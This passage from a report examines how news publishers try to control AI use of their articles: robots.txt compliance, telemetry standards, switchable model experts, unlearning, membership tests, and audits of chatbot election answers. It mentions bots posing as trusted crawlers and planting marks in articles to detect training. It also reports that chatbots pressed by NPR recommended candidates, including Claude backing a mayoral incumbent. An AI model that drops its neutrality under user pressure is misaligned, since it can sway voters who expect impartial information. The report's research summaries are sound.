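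Website owners rarely change the default setting. The opt-out appeared on 60 to 95 percent of sites on platforms that switched it on for them, but on no more than 2.1 percent where owners had to switch it on themselves, as with Cloudflare's ready-made file or a setting on the website builder Squarespace. A language model that labelled 300 sites without seeing Lawenda's results agreed with the classification on all but one.

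Most of these sites are not newspapers. Popular sites opted out between 3.6 and 13 times as often as the rest, and news sites may well resemble them. But a local paper on a hosted platform could easily have a refusal that nobody in the newsroom wrote, as a Czech shoe shop might, or no refusal at all. If the *Courier* inherited Shoptet's defaults, it would have refused the consultancy's training without deciding to, and would have set no rule for the commercial chatbot.

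Lawenda's figures are probably too low. The site lists came from Common Crawl, a non-profit that collects web pages and publishes them for anyone to use, and sites that block its crawler rarely appear there. In a random sample of Slovak domains, 4.78 percent of the sites missing from the list opted out, compared with 2.94 percent of those on it. Estimates of refusals based on Common Crawl data therefore undercount the sites that refuse most firmly.

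### Which bots obey

Taein Kim and colleagues ran one of the largest tests of robots.txt compliance in 2025. Over 40 days, they changed the robots.txt rules and used their own institution's web logs to see how 130 self-identified bots and many anonymous ones reacted. Hutiri and colleagues report that compliance fell as the rules became stricter, and that many bots seldom checked the file. Some malicious bots posed as crawlers that the site gave more access.

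AI search crawlers were among the bots that rarely checked machine-readable permissions. This is a problem for publishers that want to control retrieval, because these crawlers fetch pages for AI answers, and a purpose limit would otherwise have the best chance of working at that stage. However, the results come from one institution's websites, and a news site whose pages change every hour may attract different or more persistent bots.

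A log also identifies a bot only by the name it gives. If an unknown scraper calls itself GPTBot and ignores the rules, OpenAI gets the blame. If it pretends to be an ordinary browser, it may go unnoticed.

Enze Liu and colleagues, also in 2025, compared robots.txt with blocking at the network level, where a company such as Cloudflare refuses the request before it reaches the site. They found that network blocking protected sites better but also had limits. They also surveyed 203 professional artists and found strong demand for tools like robots.txt, but many artists didn't know about them or couldn't control their site's file. A reporter whose articles appear on an employer's website has no control over the file either.

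Notices attached to individual works haven't been much more effective. Hutiri and colleagues cite research that found hundreds of millions of items with copyright or "do not scrape" notices in CommonPool, a large dataset of images and captions.

### Reputable and unreliable news sites

When publishers refuse AI crawlers, the crawlers may be left with worse sources. In *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), Nicolas Steinacker-Olsztyn, Devashish Gosain and Ha Dao compared the robots.txt files of reputable news sites with those of sites known for misinformation. According to Lawenda, 60.0 percent of the reputable sites with such a file refused at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 percent of the misinformation sites, and popularity alone didn't explain the gap. The reputable sites named an average of 15.5 AI crawlers, while the misinformation sites named fewer than one.

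The share of reputable sites whose robots.txt files refused at least one AI crawler rose from 23 percent in September 2023 to nearly 60 percent in May 2025, while the share of misinformation sites doing so hardly changed. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues also sent requests under the names of AI crawlers and found that some sites of both kinds refused to return a page. The reputable sites' responses matched their robots.txt files more closely than the misinformation sites' did.

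These numbers don't show that chatbots learn mainly from unreliable sites. The 60 percent includes any newspaper that refuses one training bot but allows every search bot, even though its articles can still appear in answers. A publisher with a licence may refuse crawlers publicly but deliver the same articles through a private feed. Some crawlers also ignore the refusals.

Still, the pattern should worry a newspaper that wants to inform voters. The *Courier* might refuse AI companies to protect its income, while a site that invents stories about the council has no income from journalism to protect and gains whenever its stories are copied. Each paper's refusal is reasonable on its own, but together the refusals may leave AI systems with worse sources on local politics. This gives the *Courier* another reason to keep its voting guide open to retrieval, even if it closes the rest of its archive.

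### After the fetch

A robots.txt survey records what publishers asked crawlers to do, and a server log records which pages a bot requested, but neither shows what happened to the text afterward.

Publishers' logs also don't show how often a stored copy is used. The media journalist Ulrike Langer explains that an AI system may answer a thousand questions from an article it fetched once and stored, while the publisher's log shows a single visit months earlier. Common Crawl adds to the problem because one visit by its crawler can supply any number of developers. In Lawenda's study, only 18 percent of the Hungarian sites that refused crawlers by name, and 53 percent of the Polish ones, also refused Common Crawl's.

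SPUR, the publishers' coalition, wants AI companies to report what happens next. It released version 1.0 of its Content Telemetry Standard on 2 October 2026. Suppose a resident asks a chatbot why the council moved a polling place. The system fetches ten articles, gives two of them to the model, credits the *Courier* in its answer and shows an excerpt, which the resident clicks. The standard defines a report for each step:

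| Event | What the *Courier* would learn | Can it check independently? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | The system fetched its article, from the website or from a stored copy | Yes, for fetches from its own site |
| Grounded | The model had the article in front of it when it wrote the answer | No |
| Cited | The answer referred to the article | No |
| Presented | The user saw an excerpt or link | No |
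| Engaged | The user clicked, copied or shared it | No |

The "grounded" report would be the most valuable, since it would reveal uses that give no credit and bring no visit. It would also show when the model used the stored copy, because each use would send a new report.

A company could choose not to send such reports, so the SPUR Coalition has designed a way for licences to require them. Its *SPUR Content Telemetry Profile*, an early version released before the standard itself, shows how an RSL licence could require reports at least up to the grounding stage, with each event sent in real time to an address the publisher chooses. Under American law, though, a court might well treat this duty as a covenant rather than a condition, because failing to send a report doesn't involve copying anything.

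The larger problem is trust, because four of the five events happen inside the AI company's systems, and the company that reports them may owe money for each one. A digital signature would prove who sent a report but not that it was true or complete. David Buttle, SPUR's co-founder, told Langer that publishers should negotiate audit rights and let intermediaries check the figures, much as the advertising industry learned to check for fraud. A SPUR committee was due to take up auditing on 15 October, according to *SPUR releases AI content tracking standard, invites tech firms to advisory board* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

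No AI company had committed to the standard when SPUR released it, although Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had begun their own reporting of content use. Three intermediaries, including TollBit, told SPUR that they planned to build it into their products. *Controlling the Machines* (Sweeting, 2026) draws a comparison with DVDs, where Hollywood controlled the encryption and so could set terms for anyone who made a player. News publishers have no such control, and they are trying to set terms after AI companies have already built their products. Sweeting thinks the risk of lawsuits might persuade the companies to adopt the standard, and Buttle expects an American ruling against unlicensed retrieval to influence them more than anything else.

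Some publishers doubt that they need the coalition. Louis Dreyfus, the chief executive of *Le Monde*, which has guaranteed payments from OpenAI, Perplexity and Meta, asked in June why the company should pay fees to sit in the passenger seat. Buttle replied that AI companies would use the articles anyway, so such deals give only an "illusion of control". That may be too harsh on a deal that pays the newsroom's salaries, but it fairly describes one with no reports on use. Other publishers have turned to governments. *Seven publisher groups ask EU, Canada to act on AI search summaries* (Rijo, 2026) reported that seven groups backed SPUR's standard and wanted an EU–Canada summit in Montreal to produce a pledge on monitoring AI's use of news.

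A publisher would learn little about purpose even from full and honest reports. At the standard's lowest level of disclosure, a company reports which article its system used but nothing about the question. A publisher can ask for more in its licence, but a consultant's question can look just like a voter's, and the publisher would then receive information about what residents want to know about candidates, which the *Courier* should not collect.

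Telemetry would help the *Courier* most with the election authority, which could agree to send the minimum. The paper would see that the assistant used its article on the polling place 400 times in a week, and could correct the article quickly if the council moved the polling place again. The consultancy would appear at most as a subscriber that downloaded a large number of articles. Once trained, its model runs on the consultancy's own computers without looking anything up, so none of the five events occurs.

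## Experiments on whether a trained model can honour a purpose limit

Once the consultancy has trained its model, it needs nothing more from the *Courier*. A purpose limit could still hold if the articles had stayed outside the model, or if the developer had built the model so that an operator could turn off what it learned from them. Computer scientists have tried both approaches, as well as deleting articles from finished models. They have also measured how reliably an outsider can show that a developer used the articles.

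### One set of weights for every use

Suppose a developer trains a model on a *Courier* report that the council moved a polling place. Training on the next document, perhaps a recipe, adjusts the same weights, so the finished model has no part that corresponds to the report and to which a rule about the report's use could apply. The election authority, the university and the consultancy all get answers from the same weights.

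Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) explain in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* that training a separate model for each publisher works badly because models become generally capable by learning from many sources together. A useful design has to let sources reinforce each other and still let someone remove one of them.

### Keeping the articles in a separate store

Retrieval avoids the problem, because software can apply a limit before the model receives any article. Each article in the store has a list of permitted purposes, and each application that searches the store has a key that the *Courier* issued for a stated purpose. For each request, the software reads the key, searches only the articles permitted for that purpose and passes the best matches to the model. The authority's key would open the election coverage and the university's would open the archive. The consultancy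 wouldn't get a key. The filter has to run first, because removing a forbidden article after the model has written its answer would be too late.

Companies need similar rules for their own documents. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that has to match its suggestions to the code each engineer is allowed to see. In 2005, Ji-Won Byun, Elisa Bertino and Ninghui Li had already described a database in which users state why they want data. The system checks that a user's role permits the stated purpose, but not that the stated purpose is true.

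An engineer can test such a store by sending the same question with each key and checking which articles it returns. But the model that writes the answers may have been trained on a scraped copy of the archive, and the store's rules can't control what the model has already learned.

### Parts of a model that can be switched off

FlexOlmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, trains a model so that what it learned from one data owner can be removed later. It uses a mixture of experts, a design in which each layer of the model contains several parallel blocks of weights, called experts, and a router chooses which of them process each word fragment. Developers normally train all the experts together. Shi and colleagues instead trained a public model on open web text and simulated giving a copy to each data owner. The owner adds one expert, trains only that expert on its own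 texts, and hands it over without sharing the texts. Because the public weights stay frozen, taking out the expert removes everything the model learned from that owner.

Shi and colleagues tested this with seven collections that stood in for closed data, including news, computer code and academic papers. The combined model averaged 52.4 across a range of benchmarks, compared with 42.4 for the public model. When they removed the news expert, the score for writing news fell and scores on unrelated tasks hardly changed. The fall can't have been very large, since the public model already scored 76.0 and the full model 80.7. Another language model gave these scores by grading generated news text, so they are weak evidence of whether the model could explain why a council moved a polling place.

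Separation reduced quality somewhat. In a smaller version with four experts, FlexOlmo scored 47.8, while a model trained on all the same data without restrictions scored 51.5 but used about twice the computing power. With equal computing power, the unrestricted model scored 46.3.

A company that hosted such a model could switch on a news expert for the election authority and the university, and switch it off for everyone else. Of the training experiments, this comes closest to a working purpose limit. It would work only as long as the company kept the weights private, because anyone who downloaded the whole model could leave the expert on.

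The *Courier* is also far too small to have its own expert. At 20 articles a week, it publishes about 10,000 articles in ten years, or perhaps 6 million tokens. Shi and colleagues trained each expert on 50 billion tokens, more than 8,000 times as many. Many newspapers would have to share one expert and agree on when to switch it off.

FlexOlmo covers only the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, not the post-training that teaches it to follow instructions and hold a conversation. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) found that freezing the shared weights during post-training made the experts much worse. They instead let each expert's training change some or all of the shared weights in the later stages, then averaged the changed versions. Their model scored 49.1, close to the 50.5 of a model retrained on everything. But averaging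 weakens the guarantee, since removing one expert leaves part of its influence in the shared weights. A news expert might avoid this if it only supplied knowledge, because the recipe keeps the shared weights frozen while an expert trains on large amounts of text. The study's four experts covered mathematics, code, tool use and safety, so it did not test a news expert.

An operator can't get the same effect by looking for the part of an ordinary mixture-of-experts model that handles news. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) looked for separable abilities in Command A+, a large model whose experts were trained together. Under its stricter test, only one of six candidates, Arabic, was a distinct module.

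Ghosal and colleagues found a way to separate much smaller sources. Their model has a group of neurons (small computing units) that is active for every document, and a pool of optional neurons. Each source is assigned a fixed selection from that pool. Details that appear in only one source tend to be stored in that source's neurons, while knowledge that many sources repeat tends to be stored in the shared ones. They trained a model with a billion weights on Wikipedia and treated each of about 6 million articles as a source. Switching off one article's neurons removed facts found only there and kept facts that other articles also contained, much as retraining the model without the article would have. The model did as well as an ordinary one on four general benchmarks.

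If a television station's website had also reported the leaking roof, the model could still give the explanation with the *Courier*'s neurons switched off. That is consistent with copyright law, which doesn't protect facts, but it wouldn't satisfy a newspaper that wanted to keep the consultancy from learning them.

Switching neurons off protects a source only while a trusted operator runs the model. The operator can delete them permanently, but articles share neurons. Each article uses 100 of the 8,000 optional neurons in a layer, so deleting one article's neurons leaves 98.75 percent of them. Deleting 500 articles one by one would leave only about 15 neurons. The developer would therefore have to treat the whole newspaper as one source from the start. Ghosal and colleagues say removal requests that don't match a predefined source remain an open problem, and they haven't tested larger models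 or post-training.

### Deleting articles from a finished model

Most models have no such switches. A developer who wants to remove a publisher's articles from a model can retrain it without them, which is reliable but usually too expensive. TNO found it impractical to retrain GPT-NL whenever a supplier left. The cheaper substitute is unlearning, which is further training that makes the unwanted text less probable and is meant to preserve everything else.

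Researchers often test unlearning on BBC News articles, and the results depend on what is done to the model afterwards. In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) report that after unlearning, models retained on average about 13 percent of the original model's knowledge of the articles. Compression to 4 bits, a routine step that rounds the weights to save memory, raised this to about 54 percent without any attack on the model.

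*Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) attributes the effect to how little unlearning changes the weights. In a model with 8 billion weights, unlearning may move each one by around a millionth, while the steps used in 4-bit rounding are more than 800 times as wide. Most weights therefore round to the same value they would have had without unlearning. The paper credits a 2025 study with documenting the problem and reporting recovery of up to 83 percent.

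Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, tested seven methods for whether they deleted thoroughly, kept the model useful and survived compression, and found none that did all three. Some newer methods do better. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that compression raised its model's score for remaining knowledge of the BBC articles by only 9.4 points, to 28.8. *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent recovery after compression, although the model lost some general ability. Wang and colleagues' own remedy, used with one method, cut the compressed model's score for knowledge of the deleted articles from 50.1 to 28.3, but its score for knowledge it should have kept also fell, from 47.7 to 32.8.

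A publisher would also want proof of deletion. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) tested eleven deletion methods on whether the model lost the material, whether it kept its other abilities, whether outsiders could detect the deletion, and whether the provider could show evidence of it. No method passed all four tests, and ten failed to preserve other abilities. The evidence comes from comparing the model before and after deletion. Normally only the provider has both versions, so the publisher would have to trust the provider's calculation or send an auditor.

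Tiwary and colleagues improved the results by keeping the original model, which drafts each answer, and using software to reject drafts that reveal the material meant to be deleted. This may satisfy a publisher that cares only about what a hosted chatbot tells people. But the articles' influence remains in the model's weights and would be released with them.

Deletion also seems to remove wording more easily than style. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned English and Dutch models on particular works and then applied unlearning. Exact matches fell almost to zero, but the models stayed closer to the works than they had been before fine-tuning. The consultancy mainly wants local turns of phrase, so the remaining similarity could be quite valuable to it.

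Even perfect deletion would not create a purpose limit, because it removes the articles for every user. An operator who wanted to serve the authority but refuse the consultancy would have to run one model with the archive and another without it.

### Proving that a model used the articles

If a developer ignores the limit, the publisher has to prove it. A membership test tries to show that a particular document was in the training data, usually by checking whether the model predicts its words unusually well. Many published tests look better than they are because the documents used in training differ in topic or date from those that weren't.

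Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, removed that difference. They repeated the last 50-billion-token stage in the early training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model whose data and training order are public. They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents and added one document from each pair, chosen at random, to the training data. They then compared the resulting model with the published one, which had trained on nearly identical data without the added documents.

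Even with that ideal comparison, the main test caught only 3.8 percent of documents the model had seen once, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of unseen documents. A refined version caught 8.8 percent. Without a comparison model, no test caught more than 1.6 percent, barely better than picking documents at random.

The share of accusations that would be correct is more useful to a court. If half the suspected documents had been in the training data, 79 percent of those flagged by the main test would be correctly accused. If 5 percent had been, that share would drop to 17 percent, and if 0.2 percent had been, it would drop to less than 1 percent.

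Evidence about a whole collection is much stronger. The table's middle column uses a separate threshold for each kind of text, which helps the tests. The last column gives the number of matched pairs needed to detect the use of a collection four times in five, with a 1 in 20 chance of a false accusation.

| Comparison model | Single documents caught, at 1 percent false positives | Matched pairs needed for a collection |
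|---|---|---|
| Published version from before the last stage | 2.8 percent | 87 |
| Model retrained by the same recipe, with the data in another order | 8.2 percent | 14 |
| The same training run without the documents | 16.5 percent | 13 |

No real publisher would have the comparison in the last row. Each pair also needs an article that resembles the published one but that the model certainly never saw. The *Courier* could prepare by pairing similar minor stories and tossing a coin to decide which one in each pair to keep off the web.

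The unseen articles matter because a model trained on neighbouring newspapers could look as though it had trained on the *Courier*. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, training a model on some scientific papers also made others it had never seen easier for it to predict. That shift was larger than the extra effect of training on a particular paper.

Repetition makes detection easier. When a scientific paper appeared eight times in the training data, the test caught 79 percent of cases, although that figure rests on only about 100 pairs. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, planted passages up to 256 times in the training data of open models and found that how well a model recalls a text depends on how often the text appears relative to the size of the corpus. A news agency story that hundreds of sites reprint should therefore leave a clearer trace than a *Courier* exclusive.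 Wei and colleagues recommend using larger corpora and placing sensitive text early in training to reduce the risk that models reveal it, but developers who do this will also leave publishers with less evidence.

A developer can also deliberately hide its use of a text. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) imagined a dispute in which the accused company had rewritten the texts before training. They fine-tuned models on paraphrased documents and tried nine membership tests. The tests performed much worse, although the paraphrases kept the meaning. The researchers concluded that such tests aren't enough on their own to settle a copyright dispute.

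Publishers could plant marks in their articles and look for them later. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports that in its best-documented setting, a positive result was 73 times as likely when the developer had used the marked documents as when it hadn't, with false positives held at 1 percent. Such a result should raise an initial estimate of a 1 percent chance of use to a little over 40 percent. But the figures come from simulated trials calibrated to earlier research, so real models may behave differently. Newspapers also have less freedom than other publishers in choosing marks, because they can vary their phrasing but can't put an invented fact in a voting guide.

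Word-for-word recall is easier to explain to a judge, but it isn't conclusive either. Shi and colleagues measured how often models reproduced mathematical texts almost exactly. A model that had never seen the texts did so for 0.1 percent of them, presumably because some passages continue in a predictable way. The figure was 0.7 percent for FlexOlmo with the maths expert and 1.6 percent for the maths expert model on its own. A model's failure to reproduce an article is therefore almost no evidence of whether a developer used it.

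Ertan and colleagues note that in *Bartz v. Anthropic* the court relied on documents and the company's admissions, with no technical analysis of the model. For the *Courier*, a licence clause that lets it inspect training records would probably be more useful than any of these tests. If it sued the consultancy without such a clause, it would do better to ask the court for the training files than for the model.

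### What a model loses without newspapers

No test or deletion method is dependable, so a publisher that cares what its content is used for may prefer to refuse training altogether. How much everyone else loses depends on how much newspapers contribute to a model. Norway's Mímir project measured this before the National Library agreed to pay newspapers for the use of their content in training.

In that project, de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues trained 17 models with 7 billion weights each (*The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, 2024). One dataset held about 40 billion words, mainly web text, public documents and older works. A larger one, of 82 billion words, added protected books and newspapers. They also continued training a model built on the smaller dataset, using nine selections of protected material, then scored the models on 28 language tasks.

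| Protected material added | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Books and newspapers, included from the start | +6.73 percent |
| Non-fiction books and newspapers | +6.52 percent |
| Newspapers only | +6.37 percent |
| Non-fiction books only | +3.22 percent |
| Fiction only | −1.40 percent |

Training on newspapers alone produced nearly the whole gain. None of the 17 models got the same extra steps on ordinary web text, so some of the gain may come from the additional training rather than the newspapers. But the drop after training on fiction suggests that extra steps don't automatically help.

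The gain nearly vanished when the team started from the weights of Mistral 7B, a model trained mostly on English. De la Rosa and colleagues suggest that Mistral may already have learned enough for further text to add little, or that it may have trained on similar protected material, which can't be ruled out because its maker hasn't disclosed the data. In the latter case, the small difference would show only that refusing permission came too late to keep such material out of the model.

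After the results came out, some rightsholders objected to the release of models trained on newspapers that an older agreement covered. The team removed about a billion words of newspaper text, trained new models and found that they performed about as well as the originals.

A developer who builds a Norwegian model from scratch therefore has good reason to pay for newspapers, while one who adapts an existing model can manage without them. In either case, one newspaper's refusal would make little difference, which weakens the *Courier*'s bargaining position but helps the election authority. The tests covered skills such as translation, summarising and general knowledge. An assistant needs those from its model, but it can get the news about a moved polling place from the newspaper's store.

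### The same question from a voter and a consultant

Checks at the moment of use could in principle separate purposes that training mixes together. In a design by Hutiri and colleagues, software agents compare each request with the owners' conditions. A request has three kinds of component: what it refers to, how the user wants to change it, and qualifiers such as the intended platform or use. Owners can attach conditions to each, set an end date, withdraw consent, and see reports of who asked the registry about their work. They illustrate the design with music, where a single song may involve a singer, songwriter, producer, label and publisher. Hutiri and colleagues built no working system to test, so there are no error rates to compare with those for membership tests.

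A resident who asks why the polling place moved doesn't name a newspaper, so the software would have to find the relevant articles and then check their licence conditions. It can do this with a store of articles, but not when the answer comes straight from a model's weights, because that answer isn't linked to any article.

The design also relies on the user's request to reveal the purpose. Someone making a picture for Instagram may well mention it, because it affects the result. A consultant who asks about bus cuts for a campaign gains nothing by mentioning the campaign, so software that has only the text of the request must treat the consultant like a resident who asks the same question.

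The assistant could look at more than the wording of a question. Someone who asks the same question about every candidate in every village may be a campaign consultant, though reporters and political scientists do that too. Because campaign workers are rare, even an accurate detector could mostly stop other people. Suppose 100,000 people use the authority's assistant before the election and 100 of them work for campaigns. A detector that catches 90 percent of campaign workers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everybody else would stop 90 campaign workers and 999 other people. Even that accuracy would require storing each person's questions about candidates, which contextual integrity gives strong reasons to forbid when the operator is a public authority.

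Many people also have more than one purpose when they ask a question. A party volunteer may look up a candidate's record to decide how to vote, then use it while canvassing the next day.

The operator can limit how many questions each user asks without knowing their purpose. A resident would hardly notice a cap of 50 questions a day, but a consultant who extracted one article per question would need 200 days to get through the *Courier*'s 10,000 articles. The consultancy could speed this up by opening more accounts, and even with one account it would still get its answer about the bus cuts on the first day.

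## Audits of AI answers about elections

The *Courier* wants the authority's assistant to use its coverage because it expects residents to get better answers. An election exemption, which permits AI to use news for election information when publishers refuse other AI uses, depends on the same expectation. Auditors have asked chatbots many thousands of election questions since 2025 and found plenty of mistakes. But none of the published audits seems to compare the same chatbot with and without licensed news, so although they show that voters need better answers, they don't show that licences would provide them.

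Surveys differ on how many voters ask chatbots about elections. In a Pew Research Center survey from late October 2026, 8 percent of US voters said they had (Wilkins, *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, 2026). A National Conference on Citizenship survey found that two in five Americans had used AI to look up election information, but its wording may have covered the AI summaries above ordinary search results as well as chatbots.

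### Six audits

Four of the audits in the table concern the American midterms of November 2026. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation, published *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni. Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) presents results released by the nonprofit that commissioned the study. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, *Washington Post* journalists Schaul and Duncan (2026) had chatbots write guides for addresses across the country. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports findings from Forum AI, which has experts judge AI answers.

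The other two audits date from October 2025. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tested chatbots as voting advisers and summarised the results in *AP warns* (2025). The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested AI answers about news in general in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025).

| Audit | Questions | Systems | Graders | Main result |
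|---|---|---|---|---|
| de la Fuente and colleagues | 15 ordinary and 5 leading questions for each of ten states, in English and Spanish | Six models | Seven analysts with an answer key for ordinary questions, a language model for leading ones | 12 percent of ordinary English answers outdated or wrong |
| Innovating for the Public Good | Google's autocomplete suggestions, covering 63 close races | Seven AI products | Dewey Digital, a consultancy | 13.9 percent of sampled answers on voting logistics outdated or wrong |
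| Schaul and Duncan | A voter guide for an address in every US county | Six chatbots | The *Post* | 22 percent of the guides that named a congressional district named the wrong one |
| Forum AI, in Bloomberg Government | More than 3,100, on many news topics | Four chatbots | Experts | Nearly 36 percent of election answers had a factual error |
| Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens | Requests for voting advice from simulated voters | Four chatbots | Comparison with two voting-advice websites | The same two parties came first in over 56 percent of cases |
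| EBU | News questions in 18 countries and 14 languages | Four assistants | Journalists from 22 broadcasters | 45 percent of answers had a significant problem |

The rates aren't comparable, partly because the graders counted different things. Forum AI found that 90 percent of election answers failed, but an answer could fail for bias or its choice of sources as well as for inaccuracy. Innovating for the Public Good found a clear factual error in 5.1 percent of answers to all its questions, many of which asked about candidates' backgrounds and policies.

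### Wrong rules and wrong ballots

De la Fuente and colleagues also marked down answers that were correct but left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline. Of the ordinary English answers, 16 percent had this problem and 71 percent were accurate and complete. In Spanish, 55 percent were accurate and complete. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 89 percent right in English and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash 84 percent, while the other four models scored between 61 and 66 percent. Each model answered each question only once. The researchers chose states where rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so typical answers may be better.

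Arizona voters whose ballot signature doesn't match the one on file currently have five calendar days after Election Day to fix the mismatch. Every model except Gemini gave an older deadline of five business days. De la Fuente and colleagues suspect that current information was hard to find. In Ohio, the best model got 83 percent of answers right and the worst 30 percent, a gap they attribute to the models' differing abilities. A licensed article about Arizona's new deadline could have corrected the first mistake, but it would help much less if a model had found the right page and misread it.

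The *Post*'s guides omitted the congressional district in 48 percent of cases and named the wrong one in about 11 percent. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity made the fewest errors, mostly because they seldom named a district. Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ named the wrong district for more than one address in five. In Wyoming, Claude presented candidates for state treasurer and schools superintendent as the contenders for a US Senate seat.

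Innovating for the Public Good judged that 5.9 percent of the answers on voting logistics could mislead someone into missing a deadline, skipping a step or going to vote on the wrong day. Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots' Voting Errors Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises an NPR story. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

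AI Democracy Projects (2024) tested five models and found similar mistakes. Four of the five wrongly claimed that voter registration in Nevada closed weeks before Election Day, PBS reported, although the state had allowed registration on Election Day since 2019. Another test that year found errors in more than half of the answers in Spanish and 43 percent of those in English, according to Fortune (2024).

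### Advice on whom to vote for

The Dutch authority tested whether chatbots could replace Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two websites that match voters to parties through a questionnaire. It gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's chatbot simulated voters whose views matched particular parties, according to Particle News. The chatbots kept recommending two parties, with the far-right PVV first in 30 percent of cases and the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in 25 percent, according to Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025). One chatbot chose one of the two more than 80 percent of the time. Several parties hardly ever appeared, even when a voter agreed with them completely, the University of Amsterdam (2025) noted.

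More news would probably not have fixed the skew. Mistral already had a licence to use AFP's stories, and OpenAI had licensed articles from several large publishers. The task was to compare a voter's stated views with party positions, which requires manifestos, voting records and a careful method. Heavy coverage of the leading parties might make the skew worse, though the audit didn't test that.

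American chatbots usually decline at first to choose a candidate, but when NPR pressed five of them, four listed candidates to vote for. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* (2026) reported that Claude recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass, over the council member Nithya Raman in the Los Angeles mayoral primary. An assistant that used the *Courier*'s interviews could recommend a candidate for a county council seat in the same way, so the authority's licence should forbid recommendations as well as set out permitted uses.

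### Which sources the answers used

The models that de la Fuente and colleagues tested cited news much more for some election questions than for others. For ordinary voting questions, 60 percent of citations pointed to government sites and about 25 percent to civic nonprofits, leaving at most 15 percent for newspapers and everything else. For leading questions, which contained false or disputed claims, 40 percent of citations pointed to news media.

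Innovating for the Public Good found the same shift in more than 1.5 million citations. Local and regional news made up 17 percent of them and national news 10.8 percent. When the question repeated an attack on a Democratic candidate, local news rose to 31 percent, while reference sites such as Wikipedia and Ballotpedia fell from 18 to 4 percent.

So a newspaper's coverage seems most useful for questions about candidates and disputed claims. The *Courier* could help an assistant explain why the council moved a polling place, but the authority already knows where the new one is. The six models refuted 91 percent of the leading questions in English, and de la Fuente and colleagues attribute this to the news coverage and fact-checks that earlier false claims had received. They warn that models may do worse on very local claims that no reporter has examined. Five of the six failed to refute a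 claim about ballot harvesting (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina, which the researchers think was harder to debunk because it was less concrete.

The mix of sources didn't predict accuracy. The two most accurate models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini, took 95 and 38 percent of their citations on ordinary questions from government sites. OpenAI has signed some of the biggest news licences, but those can have had little to do with GPT-5.5's lead on questions where it hardly cited the press. Having some source did seem to matter. Only a third of the answers without citations were complete, presumably because the model hadn't searched. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that two of its models searched the web for 92 and 95 percent of more than 600 midterm prompts, so they still answered some from memory.

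### Banners, feeds and refusals

AI companies responded to the midterms mainly by adding official data, which they got from civic groups and the Associated Press rather than from newspapers. In April, Anthropic announced a banner directing users to TurboVote, a service of the nonprofit Democracy Works, which compiles voting rules with election offices. Anthropic later announced that Claude would show the group's data in conversations. By 20 October, OpenAI had added the same data to ChatGPT for American users, and it had added the Associated Press's live vote counts for the United States and Brazil, according to its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). Google planned to show data from state and local governments, Democracy Works and the Associated Press in AI Overviews, AI Mode and Gemini, according to Richardson's *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (2026).

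These measures didn't prevent the errors in the *Post*'s guides. The audits don't show whether the measures reduced errors, because nobody tested the same products just before and after the change. De la Fuente and colleagues collected their answers in June and reached five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack the safeguards in the consumer apps. GPT-5.5 was already well ahead of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 then, months before OpenAI switched on the Democracy Works data, so the feed can't be the main reason for ChatGPT's lead over Claude in October.

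A link to an official site might be the safest answer, but chatbots did not always give one. The States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) found that ChatGPT and Google's AI directed voters to their state's election website less than half the time. In the *Post*'s test, chatbots often put the advice to check official sources beneath a long answer that was partly wrong.

Some companies limited what their AI would answer. Amazon paused Alexa's ability to make voter guides after the *Post* contacted the company. Refusing avoids errors but can leave some voters without an answer. Innovating for the Public Good found that 32 percent of Spanish voting questions ended in a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14 percent of the same questions in English.

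### The terms of the election feeds

Public descriptions of the feeds detail their coverage but include little about their purpose. Awesome Capital's *AP adds OpenAI as elections customer* (2026) reports that the Associated Press supplies OpenAI with results for national and state races, and for local races in major American cities, through the 2028 general election. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI strikes deal with the Associated Press* (2026), the agency also sells its counts to CNN, Fox News and, since March 2026, Kalshi, a market where people bet on events. The AP, the most established supplier of American election results, therefore doesn't reserve them for civic uses. Its agreement with Google dates from 2020, and MediaPost reports that Google hasn't disclosed all the details of its election-data deals.

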